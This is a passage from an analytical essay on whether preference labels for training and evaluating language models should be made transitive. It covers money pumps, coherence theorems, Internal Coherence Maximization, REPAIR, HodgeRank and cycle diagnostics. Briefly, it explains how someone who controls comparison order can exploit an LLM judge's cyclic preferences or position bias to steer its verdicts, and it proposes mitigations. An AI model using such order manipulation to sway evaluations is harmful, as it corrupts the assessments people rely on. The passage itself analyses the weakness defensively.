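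The votes in Chatbot Arena allow a more direct test, which is whether allowing for cycles helps predict what people choose. Bakshi and colleagues fitted several flexible models, including one that can represent cycles, to part of the votes and used them to predict the rest. The flexible models' prediction error was at most 0.02 per cent lower than that of plain Bradley-Terry scores. On pairs of language models that were missing from the training votes, they did worse than plain scores. A correction with six extra parameters for ties and model families reduced the error by about 0.1 per cent on the larger set of votes, so plain scores could be improved slightly, but cycles did not account for that improvement.

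Strong majority cycles between language models are therefore probably rare in Arena. Cycles between answers to the same prompt could be more common, because each Arena score covers many prompts and cycles that run in different directions would cancel out. Finding them would require many people to judge the same three answers, which seldom happens in Arena.

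## Whether money pumps justify making preference labels transitive

Some cycles in preference labels do not come from errors, changes of mind or disagreements between people. Money pumps may seem to justify removing these cycles too, by the following reasoning:

1. Someone with cyclic preferences would, in some possible situation, knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free.
2. Preferences that would lead her to do this are irrational.
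3. These labels put A above B, B above C and C above A.
4. Therefore, we should change at least one of the labels.

Philosophers still dispute the first two steps, but even if both are true, the third does not follow. The first two steps concern a person, while the third concerns recorded answers. Connecting them requires assuming that the labels report what one person prefers at one time, and that a label should report the preference a rational person would have, even if this person's actual preference is different.

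That last assumption is hard to defend for labels in general. An irrational preference is still a preference, and a person can report it accurately in a label, just as a doctor can accurately record that a patient smokes even though smoking is bad for him.

Preference labels also aren't trades. A label records which option someone prefers, but not whether she would pay even a cent for it. The agent in *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* is willing to swap its way around the cycle any number of times for free, but would never pay to. It would give the same labels as someone who would pay ten dollars for each swap.

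A money pump does not show that any preference label is false. If a cycle in the labels comes from a labeling mistake, nobody has cyclic preferences for a trader to exploit, and the reason to correct the label is that it is wrong. If someone really has cyclic preferences, her labels are accurate, though the money pump may show that she is irrational.

### What the argument implies for each target

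If labels are meant to record what people prefer, removing a real cycle makes the data less accurate. For one of Butler and Pogrebna's sets of gambles, Birnbaum estimated that about half the students truly had cyclic preferences. Suppose 51 of 100 students do, and all 100 correctly label their preferences for the three pairs in the set. Reversing one label for each of the 51 to break the cycle would make 51 of the 300 labels false. A developer may still not want an assistant to act on cyclic preferences, but then she wants to know what the students would prefer on reflection, and she can't learn that from the edited labels.

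The money pump gives some reason to expect that preferences on reflection contain no cycles. If cyclic preferences are irrational and reflection removes irrationality, then reflection should remove the cycles. Filipović notes that normative decision theory is about ideally rational agents and usually ignores the cognitive limits of real people. Its requirements are therefore a natural guide to what someone would prefer after thorough deliberation.

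This inference faces several objections. McClennen would say that a person who sticks to her plans can keep both her money and her cyclic preferences, so reflection need not remove them. The regretful chooser in Loomes and Sugden's theory might also keep her cyclic preferences, since they don't come from a mistake that more thought would reveal. Maurice might keep his too if, as Filipović suggests, transitivity is required only in some domains.

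These objections do not justify every cycle. Herb, who wants only the highest return on his shares, should give up his cycle once he notices it. So should someone who discovers that she has been ignoring small differences she cares about. A cycle is therefore a good reason to ask a person to reconsider her answers, but she has to make any changes herself.

For labels about which option is better, the possibility of exploitation adds nothing to the logical argument for transitivity. If transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", a cycle contains at least one false label even if nobody ever trades anything. If it is not, we cannot learn from a trader's profit whether a year of agony is worse than millions of years of a hangnail. One could try to connect money pumps to betterness by assuming that it is always rational to prefer what is better. Cyclic betterness would then make cyclic preferences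 rational, which the money pump argument is supposed to rule out. But someone convinced by Rachels's circle of pains could just as well conclude that the money pump argument is wrong about rationality.

When labels report majority preferences, there may be no irrational person at all. Condorcet's three voters each have a transitive ranking, so nobody could exploit any of them in this way. A trader could exploit them as a committee, however, if they decide each trade by majority vote and do not look ahead. Say that they own A and that each trade costs each of them a dollar:

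| Trade | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | BCA and CAB voters | ABC voter |
| C for B | ABC and BCA voters | CAB voter |
| B for A | ABC and CAB voters | BCA voter |

They end up with A again and have lost nine dollars between them. This gives the committee a good reason to change how it makes decisions, perhaps by voting on a whole plan before the first trade, but the record of what the majorities preferred was accurate throughout.

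### Which verdict to change

Even a sound money pump does not show which label to change. Filipović describes the usual view behind decision theory as holding that no preference is irrational by itself, and that only sets of preferences can be. Mr. S, who was choosing between three professorships, can end his cycle by reversing any one of his preferences:

| Reversed preference | New ranking |
|---|---|
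| Full over associate | Associate, assistant, full |
| Associate over assistant | Assistant, full, associate |
| Assistant over full | Full, associate, assistant |

Each change ranks a different job first, but all of them stop the department head from taking his money, so the money pump gives no reason to choose one change over another.

Each step up in rank costs Mr. S $500 in salary, so he could choose by deciding how much a step is worth to him. If each step is worth more than $500, he should rank the jobs full, associate, assistant, as in the last row of the table. If each is worth less, he should rank them assistant, associate, full. That ranking is not in the table because it requires reversing two of his preferences, so anyone who repaired his labels with the fewest changes would miss it. If each step is worth exactly $500, the jobs are tied and all three labels are wrong.

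### What people do after losing money

The answers people change after being exploited might show which of their original preferences they would give up. Economists have tested this with preference reversals, in which people choose a safe bet over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. Most of these reversals come from how people price the bets, not from cyclic choices, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about cyclic labels.

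*Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews the early work. In 1985 Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien had people choose between the bets in six pairs, price every bet, and then repeat both tasks. In one group, the experimenters exploited each reversal once at the end of each round. Someone who had chosen the safe bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5 had to buy the long shot for $5, exchange it for the safe bet and sell that for $3, losing $2 of their initial $7.

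| Group | Reversals per person, first round | Second round | Average price gap, first round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exploited | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Exploited | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Reversals fell by about a third in the exploited group and by a ninth in the other. But the exploited group started with more reversals, and the two groups ended at nearly the same level, so some of the difference between the declines may be due to chance.

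Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu found a clearer effect in 1990. They repeated each pair of bets, taking money each time, until the person's prices agreed with her choice. Of 83 people, 29 reversed on the first pair, 16 on the second and seven on the third. Only one of the 40 people who had lost money on an earlier pair reversed on the third, compared with six of the other 43.

But the participants never got to play the bets, so their opinions of the bets did not affect their earnings. To avoid losing money, they only had to put the higher price on whichever bet they had chosen. As Braga notes, this makes the experiment poor evidence about ordinary markets. An annotation platform that penalised cycles would create a similar incentive, and annotators might learn to give transitive answers whatever they thought of the options.

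The lesson can carry over to other questions. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a 2003 experiment by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren in which people who had lost money also became more consistent about hypothetical gambles for prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear, mainly by lowering their price for the long shot. In 2007, Cherry and Shogren found the same effects when they explained money pumps with examples instead of taking money. Their participants also tended to give lower prices later for other gambles with a small chance of winning, so they had apparently learned something about pricing long shots as well as about consistency.

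In this case, experience favoured lowering the price over changing the choice. This agrees with evidence from Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman that people overprice long shots compared with their choices. But we can't infer from it which of three choices people would change if those choices formed a cycle.

People seem to learn less from ordinary trading. Loomes and colleagues had 175 people buy and sell bets in six rounds of auctions, without exploiting their reversals. Between the first round and the last, reversals between choices and selling prices went from 59 to 61, and those between choices and buying prices went from 49 to 53. In 1996 James Cox and David Grether had found that the usual kind of reversal became much less common. Among people who had chosen the safe bet, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75 to 28 per cent over five auctions of one type. But the sellers'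 prices also followed earlier market prices, so their answers may have become more consistent because they were copying the market, even if they were no surer what the bets were worth to them.

Plott thinks that people have stable preferences and discover them through practice and feedback. If he is right, answers given after practice are better evidence of what people wanted all along. *Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2010) offers some support for this. It reanalyses earlier experiments and finds that stable preferences with errors explain the results well when payments give people a reason to answer truthfully. If people construct their preferences as they answer, practice may instead give them new ones. Either way, the experimenters gave people better reasons to answer carefully and did not edit their answers afterwards.

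### Whether advanced agents must become coherent

Some AI researchers use money pumps to predict what advanced AI systems will be like. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro says that an agent must act as if it maximises expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise, others can exploit it, making it lose resources without gaining anything by its own values. His simplest example is a circular preference. If advanced systems learn to avoid such losses, one might think that developers should give them transitive labels from the start.

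In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem supports Omohundro's claim. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences fit expected utility if and only if they are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions on gambles, but their theorem is not about exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

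Thornley mainly challenges completeness. An agent that cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album might trade the egg for the album and then pay a dollar to trade back. To prevent this, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

He argues that an agent with foresight can follow this policy without acting against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and the agent preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have foreseen this and taken A.

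This argument assumes that strict preferences are transitive, so the policy does not help an agent whose preferences form a cycle. In the money pump where the trader first asks for a dollar to go away, an agent that refused to pay and then refused B would have to choose between A and C. The policy would rule out C, because the agent prefers B to C. But the agent also prefers C to A, so following the policy would mean acting against that preference.

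Thornley's argument therefore supports letting annotators say that they cannot compare two answers, but it does not support allowing cycles. Posting as EJT, he argues that incomplete preferences are useful because they give designers more freedom to build agents that accept human correction.

A critic replied to Thornley with a small theorem about cycles. Let p(x, y) be the most an agent would pay to exchange x for y, with a negative number if it would have to receive money. A trader can pump the agent if these amounts add up to more than zero around some loop. If no such loop exists, then

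if p(A, B) > 0 and p(B, C) > 0, then p(C, A) < 0

If the amounts an agent would pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A added up to more than zero, a trader could profit by taking the agent through all three swaps. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it supports only the ban on strict cycles, which is weaker than the transitivity that expected utility requires. The theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every exchange. The critic agreed and conceded that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense of the term, but found his definition odd.

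The theorem also shows why transitive labels would not be enough to prevent exploitation. In one example based on Ford and colleagues' path test, a model valued a move from offer A to offer M at $20, from M to B at $20, and directly from A to B at $25. These verdicts fit the ranking B, M, A, and pairwise labels leave out the amounts, so a check for cycles would find nothing wrong. But if the model would pay those amounts, and would accept $25 to go back from B to A, it would lose $15 each time it went from A through M to B and back.

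Thornley and his critic agree that such theorems cannot show that an AI system will have goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Rohin Shah about how much these arguments show, and argues that they imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, discusses the opposite idea, that more intelligent things behave less coherently. A reader objected that AI systems develop very differently from people and animals. Wang and colleagues' results give the reader some support, since more capable models had fewer cycles when choosing between questions, though perhaps only because their preferences were stronger.

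Even if advanced systems become coherent, a developer would still not know how to edit a cycle. An agent could avoid Mr. S's losses by adopting any of the three new rankings. If the developer chose one arbitrarily, the agent could be coherent and still give Mr. S bad advice.

### Systems trained on the labels

Developers who fit a single score to each answer do not need transitive labels to prevent exploitation. However many cycles the labels contain, a system that trades only for options with higher scores can never return to one it has given up. If it also pays for trades, it cannot end up with the same option and less money, as long as its scores are in the same units as the payments and it accepts a trade only when the score rises by more than the payment.

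The scores can still rank the answers wrongly, and removing cycles from the labels can make this worse. If a dataset contains A over B, B over C and C over A once each, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal, and the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred in every pair. Reversing the label for C over A ranks A first, although the original labels gave no more reason to favour A than B or C. A model trained on the edited labels cannot distinguish the reversed label from the original ones.

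Training with consistent scores also does not guarantee that the trained model will choose consistently. If a judge makes decisions itself by comparing options two at a time, its own preferences and biases affect the result. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever option enters the comparison last will win. For example, if A and B are compared first, A wins but then loses to C. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the result.

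Position bias creates a similar weakness even if the judge's underlying preferences are transitive. When two options are close, whoever chooses the order they appear in can steer the judge towards one of them. Comparing each pair in both orders, or preventing anyone with a stake in the result from choosing the order, would reduce the risk. Editing the judge's past labels would help only if someone also retrained the judge and checked that the bias had gone.

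## Whether imposing the constraints makes labels more accurate

If contradictions and cycles mostly come from mistakes, removing them might make the labels more accurate. That may be a more practical reason for a developer to enforce consistency than money pumps, which don't determine which verdict in a cycle to change.

Consistency constraints alone cannot make labels more accurate. Reversing every label in a set that satisfies asymmetry and transitivity produces another set that satisfies both, but every label that was right is now wrong. Any gain in accuracy therefore has to come from further information, such as the strength of each judgment or a model's prior information about the subject.

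### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues combine a consistency rule with a pretrained model's knowledge. They give each possible set of labels a score:

U = α × P − I

P is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, they hide each label in turn, show the model all the other labelled examples, and take the logarithm of the probability it gives to the hidden label. P is the sum of these logarithms, I counts the contradictions, and α is the weight on predictability. The search for a high score works as follows:

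1. Label about eight examples at random.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts another one, try every consistent combination for the two examples and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T shrinks as the search goes on.
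5. Go back to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes stops the search from getting stuck early. With the published settings, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being accepted at the start and about a 1 per cent chance after 2,000 steps.

The penalty for contradictions is weak. When α is 50, the usual starting value, one contradictory pair lowers the score no more than a 4 per cent fall in the probability of a single label would. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so they added the repair in step 3, which makes the rule almost absolute.

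For comparisons, the rule covers only a pair and its reverse. The method does not impose transitivity, and could not on Alpaca, where each request has only two responses. The rule mainly prevents a degenerate solution in which every claim has the same label, making each label easy to predict from the rest. Without the rule, the search on Alpaca almost always ended in this solution. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it rarely did, and dropping the rule made the results only moderately worse.

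Marking every claim False is as predictable as marking every claim True, so the rule can block both only if it also rules out ties. That may be a reasonable tradeoff to make the search work, but the search's success is not evidence that responses never tie.

A model trained on the resulting Alpaca labels agreed with the majority of four people on 68.0 per cent of test items. Models trained on labels from single crowdworkers and from GPT-4o scored 65.5 and 65.2 per cent respectively. The gain is modest for a test of 933 items, and the test measures agreement with the majority, who may be wrong about which response is more helpful.

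The advantage over human labels also depended on the number and quality of the human labels. Wen and colleagues trained reward models, which score answers, from Claude 4 Sonnet. Models trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by their method outperformed those trained on 512 human labels by 6 per cent on average, but did worse than those trained on 5,000 human labels of the quality used for commercial models.

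Two other experiments show that labels can be consistent without being accurate. In one, the test with poems about the sun, the method failed. The correct labels satisfied the rule perfectly, but so did labels based on any other way of ranking poems, and nothing indicated which one the researchers intended.

In the second experiment, five people guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. They were right 60 per cent of the time on the test examples and 53.8 per cent on the training examples. Internal Coherence Maximization reached about 80 per cent, the same as training on the correct answers. Neither set of labels contained contradictions, so the difference came from what the model had learned about how men and women write.

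### Coherence and the prior

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why such methods can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

χ = Σ log₂ P(answer n, given answers 1 to n − 1)

The probabilities come from a prior, which in practice is a pretrained model. Mutual predictability is closely related, but it conditions each answer on all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The negative of χ is the number of bits needed to describe the answers, so coherent answers are those with a short description. If N of the answers can be checked against correct labels, then with probability 1 − δ,

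|overall accuracy − accuracy on checked answers| ≤ √((−2χ + log₂e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

A short description is less likely to fit the checked answers by luck. Preferring coherent answers is therefore a form of regularisation, which penalises complicated explanations of limited data.

This helps only if the correct answers are easy to describe under the prior. If the model gives each correct label a 93 per cent probability based on the earlier ones, describing the labels for 1,000 comparisons takes about 100 bits. If it can only guess, they take 1,000 bits, the same as random labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among regularisers of this type, the one whose prior is closest to the process that produces the correct answers gives the best worst-case guarantee. They argue that a pretrained model is the best such prior available.

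The theorem is about maximising a lower bound on accuracy, so another method could still do better in typical cases. It also assumes some correct labels, while Internal Coherence Maximization uses none. The paper gives a heuristic argument for its conjecture that coherence alone can achieve the same result.

One of their own examples shows how coherence and accuracy can come apart. Someone has a 30 per cent chance of using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise she uses mustard or something else on burgers, and ketchup or something else on fries, with all four combinations equally likely:

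| Guess | Chance that both are right | Chance that each is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on both | 30% | 30% |
| Mustard on burgers, ketchup on fries | 17.5% | 35% |

Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent guess, but the other guess gets more individual answers right on average.

Pushing coherence too far can also make answers less accurate in practice. Qiu and colleagues had a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, repeatedly revise its answers to 100 school mathematics problems in light of its other answers. In early trials the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow, coherent and inaccurate set. After they based half of each new sample on the model's original context, accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent over 40 rounds. On separate problems it rose from about 30 to 40 per cent.

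Coherence in this sense also differs from logical consistency. The tenant who prefers whichever flat wins on two of three criteria follows a fixed rule. A model that has learned the rule can predict her cyclic verdicts with confidence, which would make them more coherent than a transitive ranking. The theory therefore supports using a good model of the judge but gives no separate reason to require transitivity.

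### Tests of imposing transitivity

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu and colleagues propose REPAIR, which turns noisy comparisons into a ranking and then generates new labels from it. The basic version ranks each item by its wins minus its losses, divided by its number of comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every item scores zero, so all three labels disappear. The method can also lose labels that no other comparison contradicts. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then B and C both score zero, and the label between them is lost.

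Liu and colleagues tested REPAIR on human comparisons of summaries. Few of the original labels formed cycles, so they reversed 10 per cent of the labels at random to simulate noise. They then trained Llama 3 8B on either the noisy or the repaired labels. They did the same with search results:

| Test | Agreement, noisy labels | Agreement, repaired labels | Sets of five without a cycle, noisy | Sets of five without a cycle, repaired |
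|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, full repaired data | 70.3% | 70.1% | 91.9% | 95.4% |
| Summaries, equal amounts of data | 71.3% | 69.1% | 92.4% | 96.3% |
| Search results | 74.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 91.3% |

REPAIR made the trained models more consistent but not clearly more accurate. The first comparison favours the repaired labels because REPAIR had roughly doubled their number. With equal amounts of data, agreement with people fell by about two points, though with 200 test instances that could be due to chance. Ranking by Bradley-Terry scores gave 71.2 per cent agreement, almost the same as with the noisy labels.

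These conditions favoured a repair, because the errors were random and the original labels were already close to a ranking. Training may average out random errors even without a repair. For search results, the standard was GPT-3.5's rankings, so the correct labels were transitive by construction. Consistency did help with one task there. When the trained models sorted search results by comparing them in pairs, the correlation with GPT-3.5's order rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

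Removing doubtful labels has produced better evidence of a link between cycles and accuracy. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs of pairwise verdicts to find non-transitive preferences in the training data for language-model judges, and discards the comparisons responsible. People agreed with the model's verdict on 80.6 per cent of the remaining comparisons and 51.2 per cent of the discarded ones, so the remaining labels were much more accurate by the standard of human judgment.

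But people also agreed with each other less often on the discarded comparisons (34.4 per cent against 52.6 per cent). Many of these pairs may have been ties or matters of taste, and reversing the label on such a pair would not have made it correct. Discarding them also leaves a judge with fewer examples of close decisions, so the higher agreement partly reflects an easier set of comparisons.

A third approach leaves the verdicts alone and changes how they produce a ranking. Instead of relying on AlpacaEval's single fixed opponent, Xu and colleagues compared all 20 models with each other, in what is called a round robin, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores. They measured how well each ranking matched the human votes in Chatbot Arena:

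| Ranking | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed opponent | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| Fixed opponent, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The last column follows from the Kendall correlation, which depends on how many of the 190 pairs of models are in the same order in two rankings. After the correction for length, the round robin put four more pairs in the same order as the human votes.

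This improves accuracy as measured by human votes, but the gain is not clearly due to transitivity. Win rates against a fixed opponent also give a transitive ranking, so both methods satisfy the constraint. The round robin uses ten times as many matchups between models, and more data would help even if the judge never produced a cycle. Xu and colleagues also tried a smaller tournament, with opponents chosen to be informative, and it did nearly as well as the full round robin.

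Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers helped far more, moving 18 pairs into the right order when the opponent was fixed. Checking for cycles would not have revealed this bias.

### Two ways to remove one cycle

Suppose a judge's log-odds are 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. HodgeRank, a method that Xiaoye Jiang and three colleagues published in 2011, splits these preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that runs in a circle. With three options, the circular part is the average around the loop, (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.8:

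| Verdict | Log-odds | Circular part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C over A | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The remainder fits the scores 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C, so the ranking is A, B, C. These scores are the least-squares fit to the original log-odds.

The other approach is to reverse as few verdicts as possible. Any single reversal would break this cycle, so one would normally reverse the weakest verdict, C over A, which also gives the ranking A, B, C. The two methods discard different things:

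- Reversing C over A keeps the other two verdicts at full strength but loses the judge's report about C and A. Afterwards, nothing shows that there was a cycle.
- HodgeRank's ranking weakens the preferences for A over B and B over C from 73 to 55 per cent. But it also measures what the ranking leaves out. By sums of squares, the circular part accounts for 89 per cent of the judge's preferences and the ranking for only 11.

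The methods can also produce different orders. If the log-odds for B over C were 0.5 instead of 1.0, HodgeRank would rank the options A, C, B, which contradicts two of the judge's three verdicts. Reversing only the weakest verdict would still give A, B, C.

Whether the reversal improves accuracy depends on how likely the cycle is to be real. If the judge certainly has some ranking, and the original log-odds are independent evidence about which verdicts are correct, the probability that she prefers A to C is 57 per cent, so reversing the label "C over A" is slightly better than leaving it. If her preferences are really cyclic, the reversed label is false. Leaving the label alone is therefore more accurate once the chance of a real cycle exceeds about 13 per cent. For one of Butler and Pogrebna's sets of gambles, the estimated chance is far higher, at one half.

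### Rules, penalties and diagnostics

A developer can ban cycles, make them costly or use them as a warning:

| Use of the constraint | If the cycle is real | If the cycle comes from error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Makes an accurate label false or deletes it | May correct the mistake or add another |
| Penalty | Keeps the cycle if the evidence is strong enough | Usually removes a weak cycle |
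| Diagnostic | Keeps the labels and prompts a check | Leaves the mistake until someone checks |

A hard rule against cycles can make labels less accurate even when every cycle comes from error. Suppose a judge has a stable order and gets each verdict wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Nine in ten of the judge's three-item cycles then contain one wrong label and the rest contain two, for an average of 1.1 wrong labels. Breaking each cycle by reversing a random label raises that average to about 1.4, because most of the labels in a cycle are correct. Choosing which label to reverse requires some evidence of which verdict is unreliable, such as the judge's confidence or repeated answers.

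Hard rules are even riskier when labels come from several judges. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* merges the verdicts of several language models and removes the cycles from the result, treating them as contradictions. But merging can create a cycle even when every judge is consistent, as in Condorcet's example of voters. Checking each judge separately before merging would show whether this has happened.

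A penalty lets strong evidence override the constraint. Suppose each verdict adds the natural logarithm of its probability to a total score, and a cycle subtracts 1 point. Reversing a verdict that is 60 per cent likely to be right lowers the score by only 0.4 points, so the cycle is removed. If all three verdicts are 90 per cent likely to be right, reversing any one of them loses 2.2 points, so the cycle stays. With enough independent repetitions, the evidence for a real cycle outweighs the fixed penalty. However, a lasting bias also survives if someone mistakes its repeated effects for independent evidence.

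When the constraint is used as a diagnostic, it flags comparisons to recheck and leaves the labels unchanged. The checks can include repeating a comparison in both orders, allowing a tie or asking which standard the judge applied. The *ELSPR* results support this use, since the model's verdicts agreed with people only about half the time on the comparisons ELSPR discarded. If a cycle remains after the checks, a dataset of personal preferences should keep it. If the labels concern a standard that gives each answer a single score, at least one label in the cycle is wrong and still has to be identified.

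If a ranking is necessary, it can leave the order within a cycle open. *BlitzRank* (2026) puts items that form a cycle on a shared tier. If B, C and D form a cycle, A beats all three, and all three beat E, then A ranks first, B, C and D share the second tier, and E ranks last. This preserves the clear verdicts, but a shared tier does not mean that the judge considers the items equally good.

*BlitzRank* also saves comparisons by inferring that A ranks above C when A has beaten B and B has beaten C. This is efficient if the judge has a stable order, but if she would have picked C over A, the cycle goes undetected. A developer who wants to use cycles as a warning therefore has to collect some comparisons that would be unnecessary with a transitive judge.
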